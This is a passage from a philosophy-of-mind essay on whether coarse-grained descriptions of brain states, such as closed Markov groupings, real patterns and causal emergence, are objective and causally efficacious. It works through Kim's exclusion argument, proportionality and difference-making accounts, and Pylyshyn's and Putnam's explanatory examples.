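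F therefore can't be reduced to the simple language, even though whether all the lamps are on doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The example is a bit artificial, because adding the word "every" to the language would make F reducible. But it shows that a reduction can fail because the vocabulary is limited, so Robinson needs a separate argument that in psychology it fails because of interests.

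### Closed groupings

For systems that change over time, there is a better way to separate some groupings from the rest. Suppose that a system is always in one of three states, a, b or c, and that once a second it either moves or stays where it is. Its chances depend only on its current state:

| Current state | Chance of a next | Chance of b next | Chance of c next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
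| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A grouping is closed, or lumpable, if all states in a group have the same chance of moving to any given other group. Let p(x, z) be the chance of moving from state x to state z. If x and y are in the same group, then for every other group H, the sum of p(x, z) over all states z in H must equal the sum of p(y, z) over the same states.

Grouping a with b passes this test because a and b both have a 0.3 chance of moving to c. The coarse description therefore has its own exact law. The system moves from a-or-b to c with a chance of 0.3 and otherwise stays in the group. It moves from c to a-or-b with a chance of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so in the long run it spends two thirds of its time in a-or-b. Someone who knew only the current group could predict the next group as well as someone who knew the exact state.

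Grouping a with c fails because the chance of moving to b is 0.2 from a but 0.4 from c. Grouping b with c fails too, because the chance of moving to a is 0.1 from b but 0.2 from c. When a grouping fails, the chance of moving to another group can depend on where the system was before, not just on which group it is in now. Suppose an observer can see only whether the system is in b or in a-or-c. If it has just left b, it is three times as likely to be in c as in a, so its chance of going back to b is ¼ × 0.2 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.35. If it then stays in a-or-c for one more second, the chance falls to about 0.315, so no single number gives the chance of moving from a-or-c to b.

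No observer chose which of these groupings is closed. Somebody made up the numbers in the table, of course, but if they were the chances for a real system, the rest would follow from them. Nor does it depend on watching the system every second. Over two seconds, a and b both have a 0.33 chance of ending up in c, and the other two groupings still fail. (Whether a closed grouping can cause anything is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

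A physicalist needs this kind of difference. It also suggests a rule for choosing the "relevant aspects" that Hemmo and Shenker left undefined, namely that an aspect is relevant if it belongs to a closed grouping. The rule would exclude many arbitrary lists without depending on whether anyone finds them interesting.

### Finding mental states in an EEG

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2009), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, tried to find groupings of this sort in a real brain. They wanted macrostates with the Markov property, meaning the current macrostate contains all the available information about what comes next. Closed groupings have this property when the microstates do. They knew of no general method for finding such macrostates, so they looked for metastable ones, which are groups of microstates that a system seldom leaves once it enters. Knowing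 how the system entered a group adds almost nothing to a prediction of where it will go next, so the Markov property holds approximately.

Their data came from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The patient had petit-mal epilepsy, which causes frequent seizures that last several seconds and make the person unresponsive. The researchers therefore expected two states, "mentally present" and "mentally absent". The recording used 19 electrodes and 250 readings a second. Of its 89 minutes, 71 were usable, which gave 1,064,435 readings.

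The method had three stages:

1. Divide the readings in half along the direction in which they vary most, then divide each half in the same way, and continue until there are 32,768 microstates with 32 or 33 readings each.
2. Count how often each microstate follows each other one.
3. Sort the microstates into groups that the brain rarely moves between. To choose the number of groups, list the timescales of the system's changes from slowest to fastest and look for the largest ratio between neighbours.

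On the first attempt, the algorithm found three macrostates, not two. One contained about 99% of the readings. During seizures the brain switched rapidly between all three, because the algorithm was picking up the individual swings of the seizure's electrical waves. The researchers then replaced the raw voltages with the direction and strength of the strongest oscillation at each moment, which change more slowly. The largest ratio between timescales rose from 2.15 to 4.23, and the algorithm found two macrostates, with 98% and 2% of the readings. Apart from brief lapses, these matched the normal periods and the seizures. When the researchers used only the oscillation's direction, the largest ratio was 1.21, too small to support any clear division.

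The algorithm found the boundary in the recording without being told when the seizures happened. But Allefeld and colleagues chose its input, and they revised that choice after getting three states where they expected two. The change was sensible because EEG signals are known to oscillate strongly even in healthy people. They agree, though, that an observer chooses the description of a system, within objective limits. The study also had only one patient, and petit-mal seizures are easy to see in an EEG without any algorithm. Detecting whether a seizure is present or absent is much simpler than identifying a headache, let alone a belief.

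Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2007), in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, give the observer a larger role in the theory behind this approach. They hold that a neural description is necessary but not sufficient for deriving a mental one. Researchers must first decide which mental features interest them, such as being awake or asleep, and then look for a suitably stable partition of the neural states. Robinson could cite this in support of his view. But Atmanspacher and beim Graben are discussing how one description gives rise to another, and they warn that levels of reality needn't be related in the same way. A researcher needs the concept of sleep to find sleep in an EEG, but a person can be asleep without having that concept.

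### Real patterns and maps

Beliefs are harder to identify than seizures, and some philosophers doubt that beliefs exist. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a "mild realism" on which beliefs are patterns in what people do. To explain when a pattern is real, Dennett uses six pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed all six by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and added different amounts of random noise. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, and in another the noise completely hides them.

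By Dennett's test, a pattern in one of these pictures is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, which takes 900 bits. A nearly perfect picture can be sent in far fewer, because the sender can state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so nine exceptions take 90 bits, plus a few more for the rule. For the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves nothing. Naming the picture "F" and sending one letter doesn't help, because a general code would need a different name for every possible picture, and the names would on the whole be as long as the lists.

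Dennett says that a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, which ties it loosely to a perspective. But he also says that a pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People see the black bars easily because human vision is good at detecting edges, but hardly anyone would notice a pattern if the same data were written as a string of letters and digits. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we miss, and those patterns "would be there all along".

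If beliefs are patterns of this kind, they exist whether or not anyone attributes them. We predict each other's behaviour by assuming that people have beliefs and desires, and this would not work if their behaviour had no order to exploit. Dennett also gives an example of a definition that picks out nothing useful. His "lost sock center" is the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it, and the same is true of R in the toy brain.

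A more radical view, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended in a 2008 essay, is that levels exist only in our models of the world. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Reductionism*, people build models with many levels, but as far as anyone knows the universe has only one, the level of fundamental physics. An engineer can model an airliner without mentioning quarks, even though the airliner consists of nothing else.

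If this view means that there are no coarse facts outside our maps, it faces Robinson's regress. A mind isn't a fundamental particle, so it would exist only in a map, and maps of this sort exist only in minds. A defender can answer that a map is a physical thing too. A brain can sort the things around it, as a coin machine sorts coins, without anyone first describing it as a sorter. That is a good answer, but a defender who gives it accepts that sorting, a coarse-grained process, really goes on in the brain.

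The map-only view is more convincing as the claim that coarse facts, like the mean energy of the four-particle gas, add nothing to what the world is made of. The 0.3 chance of moving from a-or-b to c is a fact about the three-state system, even though a complete list of the system's microscopic facts wouldn't need to include it separately.

List goes further in the opposite direction and takes the scientific success of descriptions at different levels as evidence for levels of reality. He argues that it would be "a kind of 'miracle'" if these descriptions worked so well while nothing in reality corresponded to them. Their success is good evidence that something in the world makes them work, but closed groupings and compressible patterns might be enough. If so, the success of psychology doesn't show that there is a separate set of psychological worlds.

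### When there is more than one objective grouping

Robinson's best remaining reply is that there are too many objective groupings. The system of six microstates that Hemmo and Shenker used against Davidson shows how quickly they multiply. In that system, 1, 4 and 2 follow one another in a cycle, and so do 3, 5 and 6. Six microstates can be partitioned in 203 ways, and eight of these partitions are closed. Two of the eight are trivial, since one keeps every microstate separate and the other puts them all together. That leaves six, including these:

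- {1, 4, 2} and {3, 5, 6}, which record which cycle the system is in;
- {1, 3}, {4, 5} and {2, 6}, which record how far round the cycle it is.

Neither of these descriptions is a coarser version of the other. The system's own law picks out both, but it doesn't make either one *the* higher-level description.

There are also several objective tests of a grouping, and they can give different results. Hemmo and Shenker's own grouping puts 1, 2 and 3 in state A and the rest in state B. It isn't closed, because 1 leads to B and 2 leads to A. But each starting point gives a different sequence of As and Bs over three steps, such as ABA from 1, AAB from 2 and ABB from 3. Somebody who watched for three steps could therefore work out the exact microstate and predict everything that followed. Mathematicians call such a partition generating, and Atmanspacher and beim Graben find that generating partitions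 are the ones that yield mutually compatible mental descriptions. The grouping by cycle is closed but not generating, because somebody who saw only the groups could never work out where in the cycle the system is. A physicalist who prefers one test to the other needs to give Robinson a reason.

Dennett's test has the same problem. As James McAllister points out, empirical data contain many patterns, so scientists need a way to tell which are evidence of a real phenomenon. In a brain, hardly any grouping will be perfectly closed. If the chance of moving to c were 0.30 from a and 0.31 from b, the size of the error from grouping a and b would be an objective fact, but whether it was small enough to ignore might depend on what somebody wanted to predict.

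In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that the macrostates of thermodynamics are objective but also reflect our ignorance. They depend partly on the observer, who starts by grouping the system's microstates according to whatever quantities the observer can measure. The observer then splits these groups more finely until the current group is enough to predict the next, and the system's dynamics determine when this happens.

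In the three-state system, someone who can detect only whether the system is in c needs no finer distinctions, because a-or-b and c are already closed. Someone who can detect only whether it is in b has to separate a from c to get a closed description, and ends up with all three states. The two have different macrostates for the same system, and neither has made a mistake.

But the observer in this procedure needn't have a mind. A thermometer responds to only some features of a gas, and Ann's muscles respond to only some features of her brain activity. Her body could therefore play the role that an observer's measurements play in Shalizi and Moore's procedure, much as the toy brain's fifth cell did when it responded to M.

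This blocks Robinson's regress. The regress depends on the claim that a group of physical events is a mind only if some mind groups them, but the six-microstate system has all six of its non-trivial closed groupings at once, without anyone choosing between them. People do have to choose which ones to study. If one closed grouping in Ann's brain is her pain and another is related to her body temperature, a neuroscientist's interest in pain explains why the neuroscientist studies the first grouping, but it doesn't explain why Ann is in pain.

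But a physicalist needs more than closure to explain what makes a grouping mental, because the weather and Ann's liver may have closed groupings too. A later section asks how to tell which groupings are pains and which are mere regularities. Functionalists can say that the pain is whichever grouping plays the right role between injury and behaviour. A property dualist will answer that several groupings might fit that role about equally well, whereas Ann's headache hurts in one definite way and would go on hurting that way whichever grouping a scientist preferred.

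## Can a coarse-grained mental state cause anything?

Suppose that Ann's headache at noon is a closed grouping of her brain's microstates, and that a minute later she takes an aspirin. It seems obvious that she takes it because her head hurts. But if causal closure is true, the exact physical state of her body and surroundings at noon was already enough to move her hand to the bottle, so the headache seems to have no part in causing the movement. Whether mental states cause behaviour matters outside philosophy too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it would make little sense to hold people responsible for their behaviour if their deliberations and decisions did not cause it.

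### Kim's exclusion argument

In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim (2005) turns this worry into an argument against non-reductive physicalism. Let M be Ann's headache, M* the wish for relief it seems to cause, and P and P* the brain states on which M and M* supervene.

1. Suppose that M causes M*.
2. M* supervenes on P*, so once P* is present, M* must be present too, whatever happened before.
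3. So M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*. In the same way, an aspirin can relieve a headache only by changing the brain.
4. P also causes P*, because P is enough for M, and M is supposed to be enough for P*.
5. M and P are different, according to non-reductive physicalists.
6. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination, such as two bullets hitting a heart at once.
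7. So either M or P does not cause P*.
8. By causal closure, P* must have a physical cause, so M is the one to reject.

On this view, the wish follows the headache in a regular and even lawful way, but the headache does not cause the wish, just as a moving car's shadow at one moment does not cause its shadow at the next.

The sixth step is the exclusion principle. Closure alone would not show that the headache causes nothing, because it guarantees a physical cause without ruling out others. Kim thinks that every physicalist must accept closure and supervenience, and he sees no way to challenge the exclusion principle. That leaves only the fifth step to challenge, so either the headache is identical to its physical cause or it causes nothing.

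Token identity does not provide a third option. Suppose the headache and the brain event are one event, as Davidson thought. D'Oro, Giladi and Papazoglou, in *Non-reductivism and the Metaphilosophy of Mind*, describe the standard objection that the event then has its effects because of its physical properties, and its mental properties still contribute nothing. *The Material Mind* illustrates the distinction with a red billiard ball that sets a white one moving because of its momentum, not its colour. Davidson rejected questions about which properties of a cause produce its effect, but they seem to make sense for billiard balls.

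Kim identifies the mental with the physical wherever he can. If a causal role defines a mental state, his local reductions treat each instance of that state as an instance of its physical realiser, with exactly the same causal powers. He thinks this works for beliefs and desires but not for how experiences feel, which a later section discusses.

None of the eight steps depends on anything specific to minds, so the same reasoning would exclude neurons as causes in favor of molecules, and molecules in favor of atoms. Ned Block calls this "causal drainage", as Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) note in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*. If physics has no lowest level, the exclusion principle could leave no causes anywhere.

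### Is temperature a cause?

The worry extends beyond mental states. In an online exchange about coarse-grained theories of mind, Mitchell Porter argued that such theories were property dualism in disguise, partly because many physical states correspond to each mental state. Another participant replied that many physical states also correspond to each temperature, and asked whether believing in temperature made someone a "temperature dualist".

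Porter answered that temperature is not a cause. In an ideal gas, each atom's momentum affects what happens when atoms collide. We can also define any number of other quantities, such as the square of one atom's momentum minus the square root of another's, but this quantity is only calculated from the momenta and has no effect of its own. Porter thought temperature was the same sort of quantity. It is useful for prediction, but "the temperature caused it" is shorthand for what the atoms did. If talk of mental states is shorthand in the same way, mental states don't cause anything either. To solve this, Porter proposed that consciousness belongs to a single quantum system in the brain, which would interact directly with its neighbours.

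The other participant answered with counterfactuals. We can test whether X is a cause by changing X while holding everything else constant and seeing what happens. Porter objected that averaging loses information about the particles, but we can keep that information separately. The four-particle gas with energies 1, 2, 3 and 6 has a mean energy of 3, and the ratios of the energies to the mean are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 2. The mean and the ratios together determine the original energies. If we double the mean and keep the ratios, the energies become 2, 4, 6 and 12, and each particle moves about 1.41 times as fast. In a sealed box, the average pressure doubles.

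This reply is incomplete, because Z can pass a similar test. If we hold suitable quantities constant and change Z, the pressure may change too. But the effect of changing Z depends on which atom's momentum we alter, whereas doubling the mean energy doubles the average pressure however we do it. Porter could respond that pressure is itself an average, so the connection is still only arithmetic. The lamp in the first section is a better example, because it is separate from the gas and responds to the mean energy however that energy is distributed among the particles. If anything in the gas causes the lamp to glow, the mean energy is a much better candidate than Z, and arguably better than the exact list of energies.

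### The pigeon that pecks at red

Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet target and pecks. As The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Stephen Yablo introduced this example in 1992 to argue that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. Scarlet is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson one.

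In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo accepts that exclusion sometimes works. In a Ray Bradbury novel, a boy named Douglas stands in a cupola at dawn and gives orders to the town, and the courthouse clock strikes. The clock's machinery had already guaranteed that it would strike, so Douglas's orders contributed nothing. By contrast, redness is part of what being scarlet involves, much as Socrates's drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it. When a thing's being scarlet is enough to produce an effect, nobody infers that its being red was irrelevant.

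Yablo then gives a rule for choosing between a property and a more specific version of it. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Redness screens off scarletness, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Being coloured doesn't screen off redness, because she would have ignored a blue target. A cause must be proportional to its effect, which means it screens off more specific candidates and isn't screened off by less specific ones. If Ann would have taken the aspirin with the same headache but slightly different neural activity, the headache is more proportional to her action than the exact brain state is.

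Philosophers call a property like red a determinable and its more specific forms, like scarlet, its determinates. Yablo holds that pain is related to its physical realisers as red is to its shades, and critics reject this part of his view most often. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that mental and physical properties are not related in this way, although determinables and determinates do not compete as causes. *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that different determinates of one determinable must exclude each other, as scarlet and crimson do. An animal could seemingly have two pain mechanisms active at once. Scarlet and crimson also differ only in colour, whereas two realisers of pain may differ in chemistry and wiring, which are not obviously differences in pain.

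This objection has little force against a macrostate. Being in the toy brain's microstate 1100 already includes being in M, the state of having at least two cells on, and Yablo's point about parts requires only that. But a property dualist disputes that the hurting of a headache is part of a brain state in the same sense.

Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues against proportionality itself, because some mental causes are not proportional to their effects. Suppose Ann believes that there are twelve people in a room, and says "yes" when asked whether there are more than ten. Believing that there were more than ten would have been enough, but it would be odd to conclude that her belief that there were twelve didn't cause her answer. Tiehen prefers accounts on which mental states and their realisers don't compete to be causes. Proportionality may be a better guide to which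 cause is worth mentioning than to which things are causes.

### The difference-making test

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, develop Yablo's idea without determinables. They say that the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if two conditionals are true:

- (i) If F were present, G would be present.
- (ii) If F were absent, G would be absent.

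To evaluate a conditional, we take the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and look at those most like the actual one. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails (i), because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because 200 mg would also have worked. "At least 150 mg" passes both.

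List and Menzies apply the test to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a part of the brain that encodes plans to reach for things. From the neurons' firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, where guessing would give 12.5%. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate. Without the exact sequence that occurred, another with the same rate would probably have occurred, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. So the exact sequence fails (ii), while the intention passes both conditionals.

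The toy brain shows how the result depends on the wiring. Suppose its actual microstate is 1100, and only microstates that differ from it in at most one cell count as close. A fifth cell could be wired to respond either to M or to the exact pattern 1100.

| Microstate | Has M? | Fifth cell, if it responds to M | Fifth cell, if it responds only to 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 (actual) | yes | on | on |
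| 1110 | yes | on | off |
| 1101 | yes | on | off |
| 1000 | no | off | off |
| 0100 | no | off | off |

If the fifth cell responds to M, then M passes both conditionals. The microstate 1100 fails (ii), because the fifth cell would still be on in 1110. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, since the coarse cause excludes the fine one. If the fifth cell responds only to 1100, then 1100 passes both and M fails (i), so the fine cause excludes the coarse one, as Kim expected. Both would pass with this second wiring if we evaluated (i) only at the actual microstate. List and Menzies therefore think that the exclusion principle holds in some systems and not in others. They think coarse causes usually exclude fine ones in psychology, because we expect psychological causes to work however the brain realises them.

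In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro thinks this gives too much weight to whether an effect depends on the realiser. Others have defended mental causation along similar lines. Beebee is fairly confident that some version of this defence succeeds, and she prefers James Woodward's.

The most serious objection is that downwards exclusion appears to violate causal closure. Bermúdez and Cahen argue that if Ann's intention to move her hand excludes its neural realiser, the movement no longer has a physical cause. Menzies accepted that closure is violated if it is understood in terms of difference-making. The weaker principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical condition would survive, but Bermúdez and Cahen think it is too weak to support the idea that physics can explain every physical event. If the intention explains the movement, the explanation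 lies outside physics. If the neural state explains it, we have to give up the principle that the movement would not have happened without whatever explains it.

This objection assumes that the coarse cause isn't physical. But having at least two active cells is surely a physical property, and so is the average firing rate of a group of neurons. If Ann's intention is a property of this kind, the movement of her hand has a physical difference-making cause, and closure is preserved. The intention is then identical to something physical at a coarser grain, one of the two options Kim offered. A physicalist who replies this way keeps the intention's causal role by giving up the claim that mental properties are not physical.

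Kim also objects, more basically, that a cause has to produce its effect, and that counterfactual dependence is not enough for production. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly. It can't just mean guaranteeing the effect in all circumstances, because then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would cause him not to get pregnant.

*The Material Mind* offers a clearer account, in which one event causes another by passing on a conserved quantity such as energy. It argues that dependence alone is not enough for causation. When a radio station broadcasts from midway between two receivers, the signal would not have reached one if it had not reached the other, but neither arrival causes the other. List and Menzies can exclude this case because they don't allow reasoning from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect. *The Material Mind* treats a property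 of the cause as responsible for a property of the effect if a law connects the two, even if that law has exceptions. Ann's headache could then be a real cause in the sense Kim wants, because the event in her brain passes on energy, and being a headache could be one of the properties responsible for what she does next.

### Sharing causal powers

Another way to avoid competition is to say that a mental property has some of its realiser's causal powers and no others. Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson have defended versions of this subset view.

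Suppose that in the toy brain a fifth cell switches on whenever the brain is in M, a sixth whenever the first cell is on, and a seventh whenever the fourth is on. The microstate 1100 has the power to activate the fifth and sixth cells, and 0011 has the power to activate the fifth and seventh. M has only the power they share, to activate the fifth cell. M differs from both microstates because it has fewer powers, and it is multiply realisable because both of them have its one power.

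M and the microstate 1100 share a single power to switch on the fifth cell, so they don't cause the switching twice over, as two bullets might if each had its own power to kill the same person. M has no power that 1100 lacks, so closure still holds.

*Can determinable properties earn their keep?* examines whether the subset view still leads to an objectionable kind of overdetermination. The answer depends on whether M and 1100 share the power to activate the fifth cell. If each has its own copy, there are two causes. If they share a single power, a critic can ask what M contributes, since 1100 already has that power. A defender can answer that 1100 has it because at least two of its cells are on. That is a good answer for M, but it works because M is so plainly an aspect of the microstate, and a reductionist would happily say the same.

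### Can a coarse description contain more causation?

Erik Hoel makes a stronger claim than any of these. His theory of causal emergence, which he first developed with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, holds that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than the fine one. Hoel measures this as effective information. An experimenter sets the system to a random state, with every state equally likely, and lets it run for one step. The effective information is how much the next state reveals, on average, about the starting state.

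Take a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always stays at 4. If the starting state is chosen at random, with all four equally likely, an observer who doesn't know the choice has 2 bits of uncertainty about it. If the next state is 4, the system must have started in 4, so the observer gains all 2 bits. If the next state is 1, 2 or 3, three starting states remain possible, which leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty and a gain of only 0.42. The average gain is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

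States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped as A, with state 4 as B. This grouping is closed, since A always leads to A and B to B. If the experimenter chooses A or B with equal chances, the choice can always be worked out from the next state, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information because it omits the random movement among the states in A. Hoel concludes that there is causation at the coarse scale that the fine scale doesn't capture.

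But the two experiments used different mixtures of interventions. Choosing A half the time means setting the system to 1, 2 or 3 half the time, whereas the fine experiment did so three quarters of the time. Suppose that in the fine experiment the experimenter instead chooses states 1, 2 and 3 with a chance of 1/6 each, and state 4 with a chance of 1/2. The initial uncertainty is then 1.79 bits. A next state of 4 removes all of it, and any other next state removes 0.21 bits, so the average is ½ × 1.79 + ½ × 0.21 = 1 bit. The fine description now scores as much as the coarse one. If the experimenter instead chooses A three quarters of the time in the coarse experiment, the coarse score falls to 0.81 bits.

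This result holds generally. Discarding detail can never increase the information that one variable carries about another, so a coarse description can't carry more information than the fine one when both use the same mixture of interventions. In 2017, Hoel compared coarse-graining to choosing an efficient code for a noisy communication channel. The comparison is apt, but a good code uses a channel's capacity without increasing it. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit at both grains.

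Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the equal weighting comes from outside the system. They also argued that coarse interventions can be ambiguous, because setting a system to A doesn't specify which of A's fine states to use. The ambiguity is harmless here, since 1, 2 and 3 all lead to A, but it matters when a grouping isn't closed. Joe Dewhurst concluded in 2021 that effective information supports emergence only in an epistemic sense, as a fact about which descriptions are most informative for us.

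Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, in 2025. It scores a description from 0 to 1 by how reliably its causes lead to particular effects and how specifically those effects indicate their causes. With equal weights, the score is the effective information divided by the largest value possible for that number of states. In the example, the fine-grained description scores 0.81 ÷ 2, or about 0.41, and the coarse-grained one scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Later that year, Abel Jansma and Hoel extended the method from a single series of descriptions to all the groupings of a system, to work out how its causal contributions are distributed across scales.

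The revision makes the result less sensitive to the choice of weights. Even if we use the weights that raise the fine description's information to 1 bit, dividing by its maximum of 2 bits gives only 0.5. But the gap between the two descriptions now comes from the division, which lowers the fine description's score for distinguishing 1, 2 and 3 when the distinction makes no difference to what happens next. That is a good reason to prefer the coarse description, and it agrees with Yablo's view that a cause shouldn't include irrelevant detail. It doesn't show that A has any effect that the three fine states lack.

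### Answers that a dualist can use

List and Stoljar, in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, argue that dualists can answer the exclusion argument in much the same way as non-reductive physicalists. The physicalists' reply depends on what "distinct" means in the exclusion principle. Red and scarlet are distinct in that they are different properties, but nothing can be scarlet without being red. Non-reductive physicalists can say that pain and its realiser are distinct only in this weak sense, and that the exclusion principle doesn't apply to such cases.

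For a typical property dualist, pain and the brain state always go together under the actual laws of nature. So the dualist can also reject the exclusion principle in its strong form, and apply it only to things that the actual laws allow to occur separately. Vaassen's *Dualism and Exclusion* adapts an example from List and Stoljar, in which a university committee decides who gets tenure. When the committee turns down an applicant, the university thereby turns the applicant down. Both decisions seem to cause the applicant to lose the job, although under different rules either could have occurred without the other.

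Vaassen accepts the example but denies that it helps dualists, because the second conditional is false of pain. To evaluate "If Ann's head had not hurt, she would not have taken the aspirin", we consider the closest possible world in which it didn't hurt. By David Lewis's standards, a tiny breach of a law at one place and time makes a world less different from ours than a large mismatch in particular facts does. If dualism is true, a tiny breach of the law linking brain states to feelings could remove the pain without changing any physical fact, so Ann would still take the aspirin. By contrast, removing the university's decision would require changing the professors' vote or the university's rules, and neither change could leave everything else the same.

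Vaassen's result depends on letting the psychophysical law fail while the laws of physics hold. A dualist might insist on holding both fixed, and List and Menzies don't say which standard of closeness to use. If both kinds of law stay fixed, removing the hurting requires a different brain state, and pain passes the difference-making test. White (2018) goes further in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, defending a form of necessitation dualism on which no possible world contains Ann's brain state without the hurting. The difference-making test can therefore count pain as a cause under dualism as well as under physicalism. The account in *The Material Mind* can too, if a law running from pain to aspirin-taking is enough to make pain responsible.

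Yablo's version and the subset view seem harder to reconcile with dualism, because both treat pain as something the brain state already includes. But in both cases this is an assumption about pain that doesn't follow from the theory of causation. A dualist could also accept that pain has a subset of the brain state's powers and add that how pain feels is something more than its powers. The subset view rules this out only if a property is nothing more than the powers it gives things.

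Effective information doesn't support physicalism either. Suppose that, under an extra law like Broad's, the four-state system has a feeling whenever it is in A. A description in terms of the feeling would have the same transition probabilities as the coarse description, and the same score of 1 bit. The two descriptions could have different scores only if an experimenter could switch off the feeling while leaving the system in A, and nobody knows how to switch off a feeling without changing the brain.

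## Does a coarse description explain the mind or rename the brain?

Suppose researchers find a coarse pattern in Ann's brain that appears when she sees rain and leads her to pick up an umbrella and to say "yes" when asked whether it is raining. They call the pattern her belief that it is raining, because it does what such a belief does. When asked why this pattern makes her pick up an umbrella, they answer that it is a belief about rain. The pattern may be real and may cause what Ann does, but the word "belief" seems to have added nothing. If every coarse description of the brain is like this, psychologists are renaming brain activity without explaining it.

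### Opium and sleep

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical candidate why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud. Some philosophers of the time criticized such answers too. In 1665 Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question".

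In the collection *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024), Elanor Taylor examines what is wrong with the candidate's answer. If a dormitive virtue is just a tendency to put people to sleep, the answer repeats the question. If it is something further in the opium that produces the tendency, the answer isn't circular, but all anyone knows about this further thing is that it makes people sleepy. A similar problem arises for coarse-grained beliefs. If "belief that it is raining" just means a state that makes people take umbrellas, it can't explain why people in that state take umbrellas. If it means something further, a physicalist has to identify it without adding another state alongside the brain state.

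The phrase is less empty in other sentences. Taylor finds "Laura fell asleep because she ingested opium, which has a dormitive virtue" more acceptable, and it at least attributes Laura's sleep to the opium rather than to something else, such as boredom. Likewise, "Ann took the umbrella because she believed it was raining" rules out that she took it to return it to a friend. So the renaming charge is strongest when the thing to explain is a regularity rather than a single event.

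Jennifer McKitrick, whom Taylor quotes, gives a better explanation of what opium does. It contains substances such as morphine, which bind to receptors in the brain. This goes beyond the fact that opium makes people sleep. For instance, it suggests that a drug that blocks the receptors will stop opium from working, and naloxone does that. However, two well-known examples suggest that a real explanation doesn't always have to go down to the molecules.

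### Dialling 9, then 1

In 1984 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, rushes to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can be almost certain the next digit will be another 1. The witness thinks someone may be hurt, wants to get help, knows that 911 is the emergency number and so intends to dial it.

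The next digit is very likely to be another 1 because of what the witness saw, knows and wants. The first two digits alone would not support this prediction, since somebody who has dialled 9 and 1 on a mobile phone may be calling Sacramento, where many numbers begin with 916, or Kansas City, Kansas, where many begin with 913.

A physiologist could describe the same witness in terms of neurons and muscles, but in Pylyshyn's view that description would connect only one way of learning the number with one way of finding out about an emergency and one way of dialling. People learn the number from parents, teachers or television. They find out about emergencies by seeing a crash, hearing a scream or smelling smoke, and they dial with a thumb, a forefinger or a pencil. These examples alone give 27 combinations, and countless sequences of neural events could realise each one.

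A list of realisers would include only the sequences that physiologists had recorded. It would not help with an unrecorded witness, such as one who learned the number from a cereal packet and dials with an elbow. The coarse account covers this witness without a new recording, and it also predicts what people would do in other circumstances. In Britain, where the emergency number is 999, a witness who has dialled two 9s will dial a third. If a passer-by shouts that an ambulance is coming, the witness will probably hang up.

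Pylyshyn's example is good evidence that we would miss a generalisation if we had only physiology, but not that physical events leave the witness's next move open. According to the encyclopedia, the physiological account cannot tell us that the witness will go on to dial another 1. But a good enough calculator could predict where the finger would go next from a complete physical description of the witness, the telephone and the street. The calculation would not show the generalisation, which is that this movement and the movement of an elbow in another town are the same response to the same kind of situation.

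### A square peg and a round hole

Putnam gave a simpler example in the 1970s. A board has a square hole and a round hole, each one inch across. A cubical peg with sides of fifteen-sixteenths of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one.

To explain this, we could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate from the laws of physics that no path takes the peg through the round hole. Or we could use geometry. The peg and the board are rigid, so they keep their shapes when we push them together. Each face of the peg is 15/16 of an inch wide, slightly narrower than the square hole. From corner to corner, a face measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for a round hole one inch across.

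The geometrical explanation predicts that pegs of oak, steel and ice will behave the same way. It also predicts that a cube with 0.7-inch sides will go through both holes, because its faces measure only 0.99 inches from corner to corner. And it suggests that a soft rubber peg might squeeze through. A list of the particle arrangements that have got stuck so far supports none of these predictions. Somebody could extend the list to every possible peg, but only by using rigidity and shape to decide which arrangements belong on it.

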